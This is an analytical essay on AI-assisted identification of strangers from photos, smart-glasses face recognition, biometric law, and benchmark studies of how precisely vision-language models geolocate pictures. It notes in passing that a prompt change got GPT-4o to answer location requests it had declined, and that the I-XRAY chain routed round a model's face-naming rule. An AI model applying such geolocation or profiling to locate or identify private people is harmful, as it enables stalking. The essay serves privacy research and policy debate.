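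### I-XRAY

In autumn 2024, two Harvard engineering students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that someone could connect these tools to identify a stranger. Nguyen approached a man at a train station near Harvard Square and told him that he had read his work on Muslims in India. The man, Kashif Hoda, had written about marginalized communities in India as a journalist. A month later, he learned from a viral video that Nguyen's glasses had helped identify him.

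The table shows the main components, as described in *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024) and The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (2024), a republished New York Times report.

| Component | What it supplied | What limited its misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses | Live video of the person | A small recording light, which Hoda didn't notice |
| PimEyes | Web pages showing the same face | Terms of service; PimEyes later cut off the students' access |
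| A language model | A likely name and occupation, based on those pages | No reported refusals |
| A people-search site | Home address, phone number, relatives | Requests by individuals to remove their data |

The language model read a jumble of web pages and worked out whom they were about, without recognizing any faces itself. That looks much like any other request to summarize search results. Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?* identifies the model as ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI's rule against naming people from their faces was no obstacle, because PimEyes had already matched the face.

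Nguyen and Ardayfio argue that language models made it possible to fully automate the process. A patient person could always have read the pages and looked up the address, so the model mainly saved labor, which used to limit how many strangers anyone could look up. The glasses mattered less, since the students wrote that a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked as well.

The developers wrote the code in four days, then took a month to decide whether to publish the video. According to *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024), they decided to keep the code private and to publish instructions for removing one's data from face search engines and people-search sites. Some privacy experts doubted that anyone could disappear completely from face search engines.

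The students said that the system took about a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tried, although the video made it look instant and reliable. The second figure can't be converted into an error rate, because the reports don't give the number of people tried, define what counted as working, or separate failures that produced no name from those that produced a wrong one. If the students had succeeded with 5 of 15 people, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 12% to 62%. People near Harvard may also have more photographs and articles online than most people do.

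The overall success rate can be low even when each step is fairly reliable. If the face search, name extraction and address lookup each succeed with probability s, and their errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability s³. That is about 34% when s = 0.7 and 73% when s = 0.9. The students believed that a company with its own camera feed and database could cut the time to ten seconds.

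A wrong match early in the chain is also hard to notice, because every later step may work perfectly. The people-search site then returns a real address for the wrong person.

The face search engine is the best place to interrupt such a chain, because it is the only component that links a face to web pages. PimEyes intervened only after the fact. A language model's developer is less able to intervene, because the model would have to infer from ordinary web pages that the user is investigating a stranger.

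### Agents that compile a profile

Nguyen and Ardayfio had to write code to pass results from one tool to the next. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search, can do much of this by itself. One example is OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, which searches the web, reads what it finds, and writes a report with citations.

In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company warned that facts that reveal little on their own may combine into an unexpectedly full picture of someone's life. It already trained its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even when the information is online. For deep research it updated these policies, added new training data and a blocklist, and monitored for abuse. It then tested how well the agent followed the policies:

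| Test prompts | Number | Released version | "Rails free" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 55 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Generated by a model or program | 200 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

OpenAI does not define "rails free", but it presumably means without some or all of the protections. If each prompt was scored pass or fail, the released version failed about two of the handwritten prompts and four of the others, compared with 17 and 44 for the "rails free" version. The protections clearly helped, but with two failures in 55 handwritten prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as one in eight. The scores also don't show how often the agent refused legitimate research, such as checking a landlord's business record.

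It is unclear whether any of the prompts included a photograph. Elsewhere, the card reports separate tests of text and image inputs for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page take over an agent. Before OpenAI added new protections, one attack succeeded 3.5% of the time in the text test and 18.5% in the image test, though the image test had only 27 samples. The difference is a good reason to test privacy with images too.

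Web search also makes the profiles more accurate. On OpenAI's test of public facts about people, deep research answered 86% of questions correctly, compared with 55% for o1. It gave false information 13% of the time, compared with 33% for the standard o3 model, and OpenAI found that the 13% was an overestimate because some of the test's reference answers were out of date. A user who has the right name is therefore less likely to get a false biography from an agent, whether that user is a student researching a novelist or a stalker looking for someone in hiding.

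Academic tests cover parts of this process. Liu and colleagues built HolmesEye, which combined several models to infer traits from volunteers' photo albums, but they did not measure whether it could find the volunteers' names. To test the whole process, researchers could recruit volunteers who aren't widely known, give an agent one photograph of each, and count correct names, wrong names and refusals separately. OpenAI's privacy scores and the I-XRAY demonstration each leave out at least part of this information.

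### Meta's NameTag

Meta, which makes the glasses the students used, has considered building face recognition into them. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on a planned feature called "Name Tag". According to the summary in MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), Meta was considering having it recognize people the wearer knows through Meta's platforms, and perhaps also strangers with public accounts on a site such as Instagram. Wearers would not be able to look up everyone they met.

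An internal Meta document from May 2025 proposed launching the feature "during a dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. In response to the report, Meta said it was still thinking through its options.

In June, WIRED found components of the system in the Meta AI phone app that accompanies the glasses. The code could turn faces into biometric signatures and compare them with a database on the wearer's phone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the system also stored unrecognized faces locally and that the code had been in the app since January. The digital rights group EFF examined the code, confirmed the findings, and reported that an update on 5 June had removed nearly all of it. Meta had not enabled the feature for users, so the discovery shows serious preparation but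 not that anyone had used the glasses to identify strangers.

Meta has not launched the feature. In September 2026, parents and children in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action alleging that the company had used their Facebook and Instagram photographs to develop it. Meta called the suit meritless and denied that it was building a "universal" face database. A spokesperson said the company had shipped nothing and had made no final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026).

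am730's *Meta智能眼鏡及Meta AI安全保障機制 防偷拍及保護私隱措施* reports that Meta went further in privacy information it published in Hong Kong in November, stating that it neither offers nor is developing a way to identify strangers through its glasses. The two statements are compatible if Meta is still considering a feature that recognizes only people the wearer knows. But the reported option of including people with public Instagram accounts would cover many strangers.

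### Who wants recognition in glasses, and who opposes it?

In its document, Meta proposed offering Name Tag first to attendees of a conference for the blind, but that did not happen. Ardayfio suggested that a modified I-XRAY could also help people with Alzheimer's recognize relatives. These uses mostly involve friends and family, so a small gallery of people who have given permission would usually be enough. Recognizing strangers from their Instagram accounts would help these users much less.

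Privacy groups oppose even limited facial recognition in mass-market glasses. In March 2026, 64 organizations wrote to Meta, its partner EssilorLuxottica, Congress and regulators (Consumer Federation of America, *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition*, 2026). The next month, a coalition of more than 70 organizations, led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), called the feature "a red line society must not cross". The coalition also warned that stalkers and federal agents could silently check people's identities, in a letter quoted by EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed it.

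The disagreement depends largely on whether a small database would stay small. Meta already holds photographs of an enormous number of people, and a software update could change whom its glasses recognize. EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of them in 2025. The privacy groups' fear is therefore reasonable, but it supports a binding limit on the database as much as a complete ban.

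Google will bar face recognition of bystanders on its own glasses and hide faces before video reaches Gemini, its assistant, according to CNA's *Warby Parker bets on Google AI glasses for growth* (2026). The ban may be hard to enforce. Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* reports that Google's documentation describes no system-wide control that would stop another company's app from analyzing faces once it has permission to use the camera.

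A recording light on smart glasses offers bystanders little protection from identification. Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters* explains that the light on newer Meta glasses stays off when the wearer asks the assistant about something in view. Meta says its consumer AI features do not currently use face recognition. If that changed, a stranger might get no signal that they were being identified.

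### Laws on faces and voiceprints

Illinois has one of the strongest American laws on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, and there is no comparable federal law. The act covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but not photographs themselves. A company must tell people why it is collecting such data and how long it will keep them, and must get written consent. A successful plaintiff can get $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the act over its photo-tagging feature.

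Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. According to the regulation's preamble, a photograph counts as biometric data only when somebody processes it with technical means that allow unique identification. The rule can cover voices as well as faces.

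The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice read that exemption narrowly in 2014, when it held that a home security camera filming a public street fell outside it. The same reasoning could apply to smart glasses that identify people on the street.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security camera footage. The ban targets the kind of database that a face search engine needs. It does not cover voice recordings, so someone who scraped podcasts to build a voiceprint database would have to consider the GDPR instead.

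The Act bans real-time identification in public places only for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions, so the ban would not stop a consumer product like NameTag. But other identification systems can fall into the Act's high-risk class. Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology, warned that some biometric features in smart glasses could be illegal. Five governments, including Germany's and France's, have asked for clearer rules, while acknowledging that the glasses can help people with visual impairments.

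Clearview AI built a face search engine from scraped photographs. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million under the GDPR in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company, which has no office in the EU, has disputed that the GDPR applies to it. In 2022, it also settled an ACLU lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses and individuals anywhere in the United States. That restriction probably did more for ordinary people than the European fines, because it limited who could use the product.

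### An assistant that stores no face template

These laws are much harder to apply to a general assistant that describes a photograph and then discards it. The assistant computes vectors from the picture, but it doesn't keep a gallery of named templates. The AI Act defines biometric identification as comparing a person's biometric data with data stored in a database. A model that names a celebrity from what it learned in training arguably doesn't make that comparison.

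Whether Illinois law covers the vectors may depend on whether they can identify anyone. In the face-data case that Facebook won, a federal appeals court reasoned in 2024 that the numerical signatures the company had computed from non-users' faces could not identify those people. A developer could make the same argument about a private person whose name the model never learned. The argument would be less convincing for a celebrity, because CLIP's vectors can be used to pick many celebrities' names from a list.

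Storing nothing is a weaker defense under the GDPR, which covers use as well as storage. An assistant that compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same woman is probably processing biometric data, even if it deletes both immediately, while one that only reports that she is smiling probably isn't. If the assistant saved a template of her face to recognize her next week, its developer would struggle to avoid either Article 9 or the Illinois law.

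Biometric law may not apply to the language model in a system like I-XRAY, since the search engine compares the faces and the model only reads web pages. In Europe, the resulting profile is still personal data, so the GDPR's general rules can apply to whoever compiled it. An American who finds that a stranger has compiled her name, address and relatives' names from public pages may have to rely on whatever privacy or stalking laws her state has.

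## How precisely can a model locate a photograph?

A photograph can reveal where someone lives even if nobody can identify the people in it. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V generally couldn't locate a photograph more precisely than the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a person's exact location with the model alone. But OpenAI gave no distance or percentage, and its qualifier "in most cases" could still leave many exceptions. By 2025 the best models could place nearly one in five ordinary phone pictures from California within about half a kilometer of where they were taken. On street views from around the world, even good models often missed by hundreds of kilometers.

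### From matching pictures to reasoning about them

IM2GPS, a 2008 system by James Hays and Alexei Efros, located a photograph by searching a large collection of photographs with known coordinates for those that looked most like it. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* that such matching works well for landmarks but struggles on a global scale, because distant places can look alike. The collection must also include a photograph of roughly the right place.

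PlaNet (2016) divided the map into cells and trained a network to pick the right one, so the size of the cells limits the network's precision. The Earth has about 148 million square kilometers of land, so 20,000 equal cells would average 7,400 square kilometers each. Shrinking them to 3 square kilometers would require nearly 50 million cells, and most would contain too few photographs to learn from.

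Later systems adapted CLIP, the model that learned to link pictures with captions. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, GeoCLIP, which learned to link pictures with coordinates from 4.72 million photographs with known locations. Given a new picture, it returns the coordinates whose vector best matches the picture's.

A vision-language model needs no special training to locate a photograph. It can describe the clues in the picture, combine them with general knowledge from its training, and write an address or coordinates. Suppose a photograph shows cars driving on the left, signs in English, and eucalyptus trees along the road. Each clue fits several countries, but together they suggest Australia. The style of a road marking or a utility pole may then narrow the search to one state.

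In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Zhang and colleagues sorted the clues mentioned by three leading models into 102 categories. Regional visual style, architecture, vegetation and lighting were among the most common, and the models also used license plates, street signs and trash bins. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 correctly identified a church in the Chinese city of Suzhou. After the researchers covered its steel cross, o3 could name only the city, based on the water and the skyline.

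A model's explanation doesn't always show how it located a photograph. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* that a model may rely on details it never mentions. Covering part of a picture, as in the Suzhou experiment, is a better test of whether a clue mattered.

### How researchers measure the error

Most studies compute the distance between the guessed and true coordinates along the Earth's surface. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ the differences in latitude and longitude, and r the Earth's radius of 6,371 km, the distance is

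d = 2r × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2) )

A few guesses on the wrong continent can greatly increase a model's average error, so researchers also report the median error, which half the guesses beat. But the median can fail to reflect the most dangerous guesses, which are the most precise ones. A model that locates 49% of pictures exactly and misses the rest by 200 km has a median error of 200 km. A model that misses every picture by 190 km has a lower median error, even though only the first model could lead someone to the right street.

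The share of guesses within a fixed distance is more useful for judging the danger to a person. Grainge and colleagues use four common distances:

| Distance from the true location | Usual label | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Street | 3 km² |
| 25 km | City | 1,960 km² |
| 200 km | Region | 126,000 km² |
| 750 km | Country | 1.8 million km² |

At 1,000 people per square kilometer, nearly two million people live within a 25 km radius and about 3,000 within a 1 km radius. A man looking for a former partner can't search the larger area house by house, but in a weekend he can walk every street in the smaller one, about 3 square kilometers, looking for her car or the blue fence in the picture.

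### Street views and social media pictures

Jay and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries. The images came from random points in or near cities, and each showed a single view in a random direction. The researchers prompted each model to act as a competitive player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from Street View.

OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median error of 183 km. It named the right country 84.5% of the time and the right city 14.2% of the time. Its worst guesses raised its mean error to 681 km. GPT-4o had a median error of 216 km, and the only other models below 300 km were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience, including the researchers, had a median error of 3,737 km.

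On this test, even o1 usually failed to name the city, so OpenAI's 2023 statement if anything overstated the models' ability. But people rarely share a picture of a random stretch of road. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of pictures, including GPTGeoChat, which resembles what people post on social media. The table shows results for GPT-4.1, the most accurate model at short distances, and for GPT-4 Turbo, a close successor to GPT-4V.

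| Pictures | Distance counted as correct | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTGeoChat, like social media posts | 1 km | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| IM2GPS, from Flickr | 1 km | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| IM2GPS3k, from Flickr | 1 km | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| OSV5, worldwide street views | 100 km | 4.0% | 11.6% |

The contrast between the first and last rows is even greater than it looks, because they use different distance thresholds. GPT-4.1 located most of the social media-like pictures to within 1 km, but only about one in nine street views to within 100 km.

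About 85% of the GPTGeoChat pictures contain text. If a picture shows the name of a restaurant, the model can often read it and recall the address. This is still a privacy risk, because people post pictures of themselves outside restaurants, but the 61% doesn't apply to a picture without text, such as one taken in a garden.

The 61% figure is also less exact than it appears. GPTGeoChat has 1,000 pictures, but all 25 models' scores on it are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had used the full set. They probably tested 100 pictures. With 61 correct out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 70%.

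GPT-4 Turbo's 60% suggests that OpenAI's statement may have underestimated the risk for many pictures that people post, even if it was accurate for the pictures OpenAI tested. GPT-4 Turbo is much like GPT-4V, and it could often narrow the location to an area much smaller than a city when the picture contained helpful text.

### Ordinary pictures taken with a phone

Luo and colleagues came closer to testing the privacy risk directly. They took 500 iPhone pictures in California, posing in some of them to create realistic scenes, and asked 11 models and 268 people without special training to locate the pictures. They counted how often a guess fell within 564 meters of the true location, a threshold based on the definition of "precise geolocation" in California's privacy law. A circle with that radius covers 1 square kilometer.

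| | Pictures answered | Median error when answering | Share of all pictures located within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% |
| People | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error was 4.6 km, much less than the width of a large city. It located three times as many pictures within 564 meters as the human participants did. When o3 could give three guesses instead of one, the share of pictures it located within that distance rose from 14.7% to 20.1%. The higher figure is relevant too, because a stalker can check three places.

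GPT-4o has by far the smallest median error, but it answered only about one picture in eight, and those were mostly easy ones. The last column avoids this distortion by counting unanswered pictures as misses. When Luo and colleagues told GPT-4o to analyze the clues first, it answered 74% of the pictures it had previously declined, with a median error of 15.5 km.

The human participants' median error was 37 km, about a hundredth of the human median error in Jay and colleagues' worldwide test. Many participants may have recognized California or guessed a large city there. Models can benefit from the same shortcut, so these results don't show how well they would locate photos of rural Poland.

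An earlier version of the study, from April 2025, contained a more alarming figure, with o3 coming within a mile of the right place for 60% of 50 Street View pictures of people near private homes in several American cities. Luo and colleagues had tried several prompts and kept the most accurate answer for each picture, which a stalker couldn't do without already knowing the location.

The current version uses one randomly chosen prompt for each of what appear to be the same 50 pictures. With web search, o3's median error was 1.1 km, so it was still within a mile for more than half of them, and choosing the best answers may not have changed the result much. But 50 pictures is a small sample, and the better-known 60% is less informative about ordinary phone pictures than the 14.7%.

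### What a caption gives away

People often caption the pictures they post. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested how much captions help ten models locate 1,080 Korean street views. The study used each picture alone, then with a caption that read like an ordinary post about the day, then with a high-risk caption that named the place or its surroundings. The table shows the share of guesses within 1 km.

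| Model | Picture alone | With ordinary caption | With high-risk caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| o3 | 9.9% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.1% | 2.9% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

Ordinary captions made little difference and sometimes misled the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase such as "a convenience store near a subway" may lead a model to look for irrelevant details.

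The large gain from high-risk captions is less surprising, because the caption already contained much of the answer. Even then, no model came within 100 meters more than 9.2% of the time. A model may be able to identify which part of Busan a café is in without being able to give its exact coordinates. The user can type the café's name into a map, so a test that scores only coordinates can understate what the model has revealed.

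### What zooming and searching add

Zooming in on part of a photograph can make a clue readable to a model. Suppose a phone picture is 4,000 pixels wide, and the software shrinks it to 512 pixels wide before dividing it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A street sign that was 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 13, less than the width of one patch, and its letters disappear. If the model first crops the sign from the original and enlarges it, the letters can fill many patches.

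Web search also helps, because a model can look up places it doesn't know. If it reads "Rosa's Bakery" on a window, a search can return the shop's address. The search can also show that Rosa's has a second branch, and the model can compare both branches with the picture. In the 50-picture test, o3 located 17 pictures within 564 meters with web search and 8 without it.

Reverse image search has given mixed results. Jay and colleagues had GPT-4o guess before and after seeing the top ten results from Google Lens, and its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km. They blame irrelevant search results, which is plausible. They also report that the share of guesses in the correct country fell from 80.4% to 3.7%. The second figure looks wrong, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar median error of 382 km in the main test and named the right country 70.5% of the time. A fault in recording the second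 answers may explain part of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues built GEO-Detective, an agent that can crop pictures, run reverse image searches and reuse prompts that worked on similar pictures. They compared it with o3 alone on 1,000 Flickr pictures, which they had sorted by difficulty. Combining their results across the difficulty levels gives these approximate totals:

| System | Pictures with the correct city |
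|---|---|
| o3 alone | 283 |
| o3 with reverse image search | 304 |
| o3 with cropping and reverse image search | 269 |
| GEO-Detective | 301 |

Reverse image search alone did about as well as the full agent, and adding cropping to the search made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues credit cropping combined with search for a gain on difficult pictures, but in their table the 40.4% they quote is for a version without cropping. A cropped image may bring up more irrelevant matches than the whole scene. Zooming could still help a model that only needs to read a sign.

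The full agent answered about 125 more pictures than o3 alone, counting "unknown" and similar replies as no answer, but it got only 18 more cities right. Most of its extra answers must therefore have named a wrong city or no city at all.

Reverse search also has an advantage on Flickr pictures that it would lack on private ones, because it may find the original Flickr page or another photograph of the same scene, with a caption that gives the place. When Zhang and colleagues used the California pictures from Luo and colleagues instead, their agent did better on difficult pictures but slightly worse on some easier ones.

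Seeing more of a place helps more consistently. Jay and colleagues let models turn the Street View camera and revise their guess. By the fifth guess, the mean error had fallen by 28.1% for GPT-4o and 30.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single photograph offers only one view, but someone who posts five pictures from the same balcony may give a model much the same advantage.

### Models against champion players

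*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these tests and includes models from 2026. It placed 23 models in an offline copy of Street View, where they could turn, zoom and move along the road. One set of tasks came from 42 rounds of the GeoGuessr world finals in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose another 80 locations, excluding any whose starting view showed a famous landmark.

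They scored each guess with what players believe to be the game's formula:

score = 5,000 × e^(−10d/14,917)

where d is the error in kilometers. An exact guess earns 5,000 points. In the championship rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, compared with 4,770 for the better of the two human finalists in each round.

Mao and colleagues convert these averages to distances of 207 km and 70 km, but neither is a typical error. If a model guessed 41 of the 42 locations exactly and didn't answer the last, its average would be 4,881 points, which the formula converts to 36 km. The score also measures privacy risk poorly. A guess 25 km away scores less than 2% lower than a guess 1 km away (4,917 points against 4,997), even though that difference in distance could decide whether a stalker finds someone.

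Claude Opus 4.8 improved to 4,646 points when the researchers stopped it from moving, partly because moving uses up the 40 steps allowed. In that run it usually viewed less than a third of the scene around it. A few views from one spot, which are closer to what a photograph provides, can therefore be enough for a very good guess.

Naming the exact street was still hard. The five models that were best at naming places identified the country in 82–89% of cases, but the street in only 27–45%. There were 11 questions about streets, so each of these models got only three to five right.

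Jay and colleagues had already claimed in 2025 that a model could beat players in GeoGuessr's top division after seeing three views, but they took the players' results from another study, which used different locations. Mao and colleagues' comparison is better because the models and the finalists faced the same rounds, although players had a map and only one minute, while models had up to 40 steps and no map. Taking the better of two human guesses also favors the humans. The best tested model was probably somewhat worse than the world's top players and far better than most people.

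The test doesn't show how often a 2026 model can find a home from a private picture. To find out, researchers could repeat the California study with current models and unpublished photographs from several countries.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which pictures were tested. Shop names and station signs identify a place much more precisely than trees do. In the Korean study, models came within 20 km on 40% of pictures with transport signs and 29% of those without text. Homes and natural scenery were the hardest to locate to within a short distance. This is somewhat reassuring for people who post pictures of their own street, but it is an average, and an unusual house can still be easier to locate.

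Models also do better in well-photographed cities. In Korea they located 37% of urban scenes within 20 km but only 14% of rural ones, and they often mistook smaller cities for Seoul. To measure this bias, Wang and colleagues calculated the entropy of each model's guesses,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of guesses that named city i. A model that divided its guesses equally among n cities would have an entropy of log₂ n. Gemini 2.5 Pro's value of 5.06 is therefore equivalent to an even spread over about 33 cities, while Qwen2-VL-72B's 1.91 is equivalent to fewer than four.

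A model that guesses the capital can appear skilled at locating photographs. A quarter of the Korean pictures came from Seoul, and nearly all of Seoul lies within 20 km of its center. If a program always answered "central Seoul", about 25% of its answers would be that close to the right place. Qwen2-VL-72B got 28.8% within 20 km, hardly any better, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.2%.

A model can also score too high if it saw the test pictures in training. The IM2GPS pictures have been public for years, so a model may have seen some of them, perhaps with captions that named the place. Zhang and colleagues argue that such exposure would affect o3 and their o3-based agent equally. If so, the comparison between the two is still fair, but both scores could be too high.

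Mao and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing results on the televised championship rounds with results on their own new locations. The models ranked almost identically on the two sets, and 19 of the 23 scored higher on the new locations, so exposure to old finals doesn't seem to have helped. Luo and colleagues took new pictures to avoid the problem, though a model may still have seen other photographs of the same streets.

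Studies treat missing answers differently. Grainge and colleagues found that o3 came within 1 km on only 37% of the social media-like pictures, well behind GPT-4.1, yet had the best average accuracy at naming cities and countries. Across the four sets, o3 failed to give usable coordinates 33% of the time. In the GeoGuessr test, GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points on the 80 new locations, but 4,324 on those it answered. It may have answered only the easier ones, but its low overall score still reflects its willingness to guess more than its knowledge of places.

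Results also depend on whether a study scores place names or distances. On the California pictures, Luo and colleagues found that the best models had median errors of a few kilometers. Zhang and colleagues found that models named the right city less than 24% of the time in most of their tests, but they counted "unknown" as wrong. Scoring by city can also mark a guess 5 km away as wrong because it may fall across a city boundary, even though the boundary makes no difference to a stalker.

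## Should assistants refuse to locate photographs?

OpenAI's early system cards had rules about identifying people in photographs but none about working out where a photograph was taken. Within days of releasing o3 on 16 April 2025, the company was answering press questions about users locating photographs with the model.

### April 2025

On 17 April, BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) reported that people were using ChatGPT as a location search tool, and TechCrunch published a similar story. Users uploaded pictures of restaurants and streets, and ChatGPT correctly identified a library in Australia from one picture. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach, and it identified the beach as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

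Viral examples are a biased sample because few people post wrong guesses. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) tried eight of its writers' pictures and credited ChatGPT with five correct answers. That count was generous, since one of the five was apparently a pavilion in Athens that ChatGPT placed in a park a mile away. ChatGPT also recognized Istanbul from some apartment blocks but confidently named the wrong district.

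In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) describes testing o3 on a photo he took from a bar near his home in El Granada, California. The photo showed a house, a fence, a bit of road and some hills. The model spent almost seven minutes on it, repeatedly cropping and enlarging parts of the picture. It first guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, and offered El Granada as its second choice.

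Willison later realized that ChatGPT had access to his approximate location, which makes the second guess less impressive. He removed the stored location data from pictures taken in Madagascar and Buenos Aires, repeated the trial with them, and found the answers convincing. Two days later, he described an experiment by Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, who planted false coordinates in picture files. In one case, o3 detected that the coordinates were in Bangkok but the picture showed a coffee-growing region in the Andes.

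In a reply to TechCrunch quoted by PetaPixel, OpenAI listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the benefits of the new models. It also said that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and acted against abuse. Of these measures, only the one against identifying people is specific to images, and a user can find a stranger's street without asking for a name.

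The o3 card has the same gap. OpenAI wrote there that image input brings known safety risks, and it tested two of them, person identification and ungrounded inference. It reported no geolocation test, although it had named the privacy risk in its 2023 GPT-4V card. Red teamers also compared several models' answers to image prompts and tended to find o3 and o4-mini safer than o1 and GPT-4o, but the card doesn't list the topics they tried. The launch announcement didn't explicitly mention locating pictures either, as heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* pointed out.

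Perhaps OpenAI had decided to allow geolocation and so had no refusal rate to report. It could still have published an accuracy figure, so that people would know what strangers could now learn from their pictures.

### What a refusal would cost

Journalists locate pictures to check, for example, whether a video of an airstrike shows the town named in the caption. In June 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests on language models and Google Lens. A version of o4-mini did best, and Lens beat most of the other models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. If assistants refused all such requests, investigators would lose a useful tool and stalkers could still use Lens.

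Grainge and colleagues list disaster response, navigation and geography education as further benefits. The emergency argument is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's reply gave no example of a rescue, and a caller's phone can usually report its position more precisely than a model can estimate it from a photo. Geolocation could help more with pictures that flood victims post online, but a confident error might send rescuers to the wrong place.

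Most requests to locate a photograph are presumably more ordinary, and refusing them protects nobody. Someone might want to swim at a cove they saw in a picture, or learn where their grandmother's holiday slides were taken.

Another argument against refusing is that skilled people could already locate photographs. In TechRadar's *Beware, another ChatGPT trend threatens your privacy*, Miguel Fornés of the security company Surfshark agreed that reverse image search is nothing new, but said that AI models had become like a private investigator for the user. He is right on both points. Few people used to have the skill, and few of those would have spent an evening helping a stranger find an ex-wife.

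### The person in the picture

Low cost matters because a stalker can try every picture that someone has posted. Suppose a model can place one ordinary picture in five to within a few streets, roughly what the best model managed in California. If ten pictures come from the same neighborhood and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one good guess is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The true figure is probably lower, since a neighborhood that is hard to recognize in one picture will often be hard to recognize in the next. The stalker also doesn't know which guess is right. But wrong guesses tend to scatter, so three guesses on the same few streets would be a strong hint that they are right.

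The person at risk may not have agreed to be photographed or to have the picture posted. A friend can post it, or a tourist can catch a passer-by in the background.

However, there appears to be no well-documented case of a stalker finding someone by asking an assistant to locate a picture. TechRadar warns of stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) but names no victim, and most of the experts it quotes work for companies that sell security or privacy products. Even so, locating a photo can lead to real harm. In 2019, Japanese media reported that a man had assaulted a pop singer after working out her railway station by hand, using Google Street View and a reflection in her eyes in a selfie.

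The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because victims may never learn how somebody found them. Still, developers are weighing an everyday benefit against a harm that is so far mostly predicted. That supports withholding precise locations for a narrow class of pictures, but not refusing to locate all photographs.

### Between a full answer and a refusal

One compromise is to limit precision, for example by naming the city but not the street. Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, tested whether a second model could enforce such a limit by monitoring the conversation. They collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V about a picture's location, and labeled how much each answer revealed. Ordinary models with a suitable prompt detected leaks of the country or city as well as specially trained models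 did. The finer leaks that matter most to someone in hiding, such as the name of a restaurant or building, seemed to require special training to detect.

Limiting answers to the city is also uneven, because Tokyo has millions of residents and El Granada has a few thousand. A developer could instead have the assistant name only areas with at least, say, 100,000 inhabitants. Even that would reveal too much about a woman who has moved to another city without telling her former partner.

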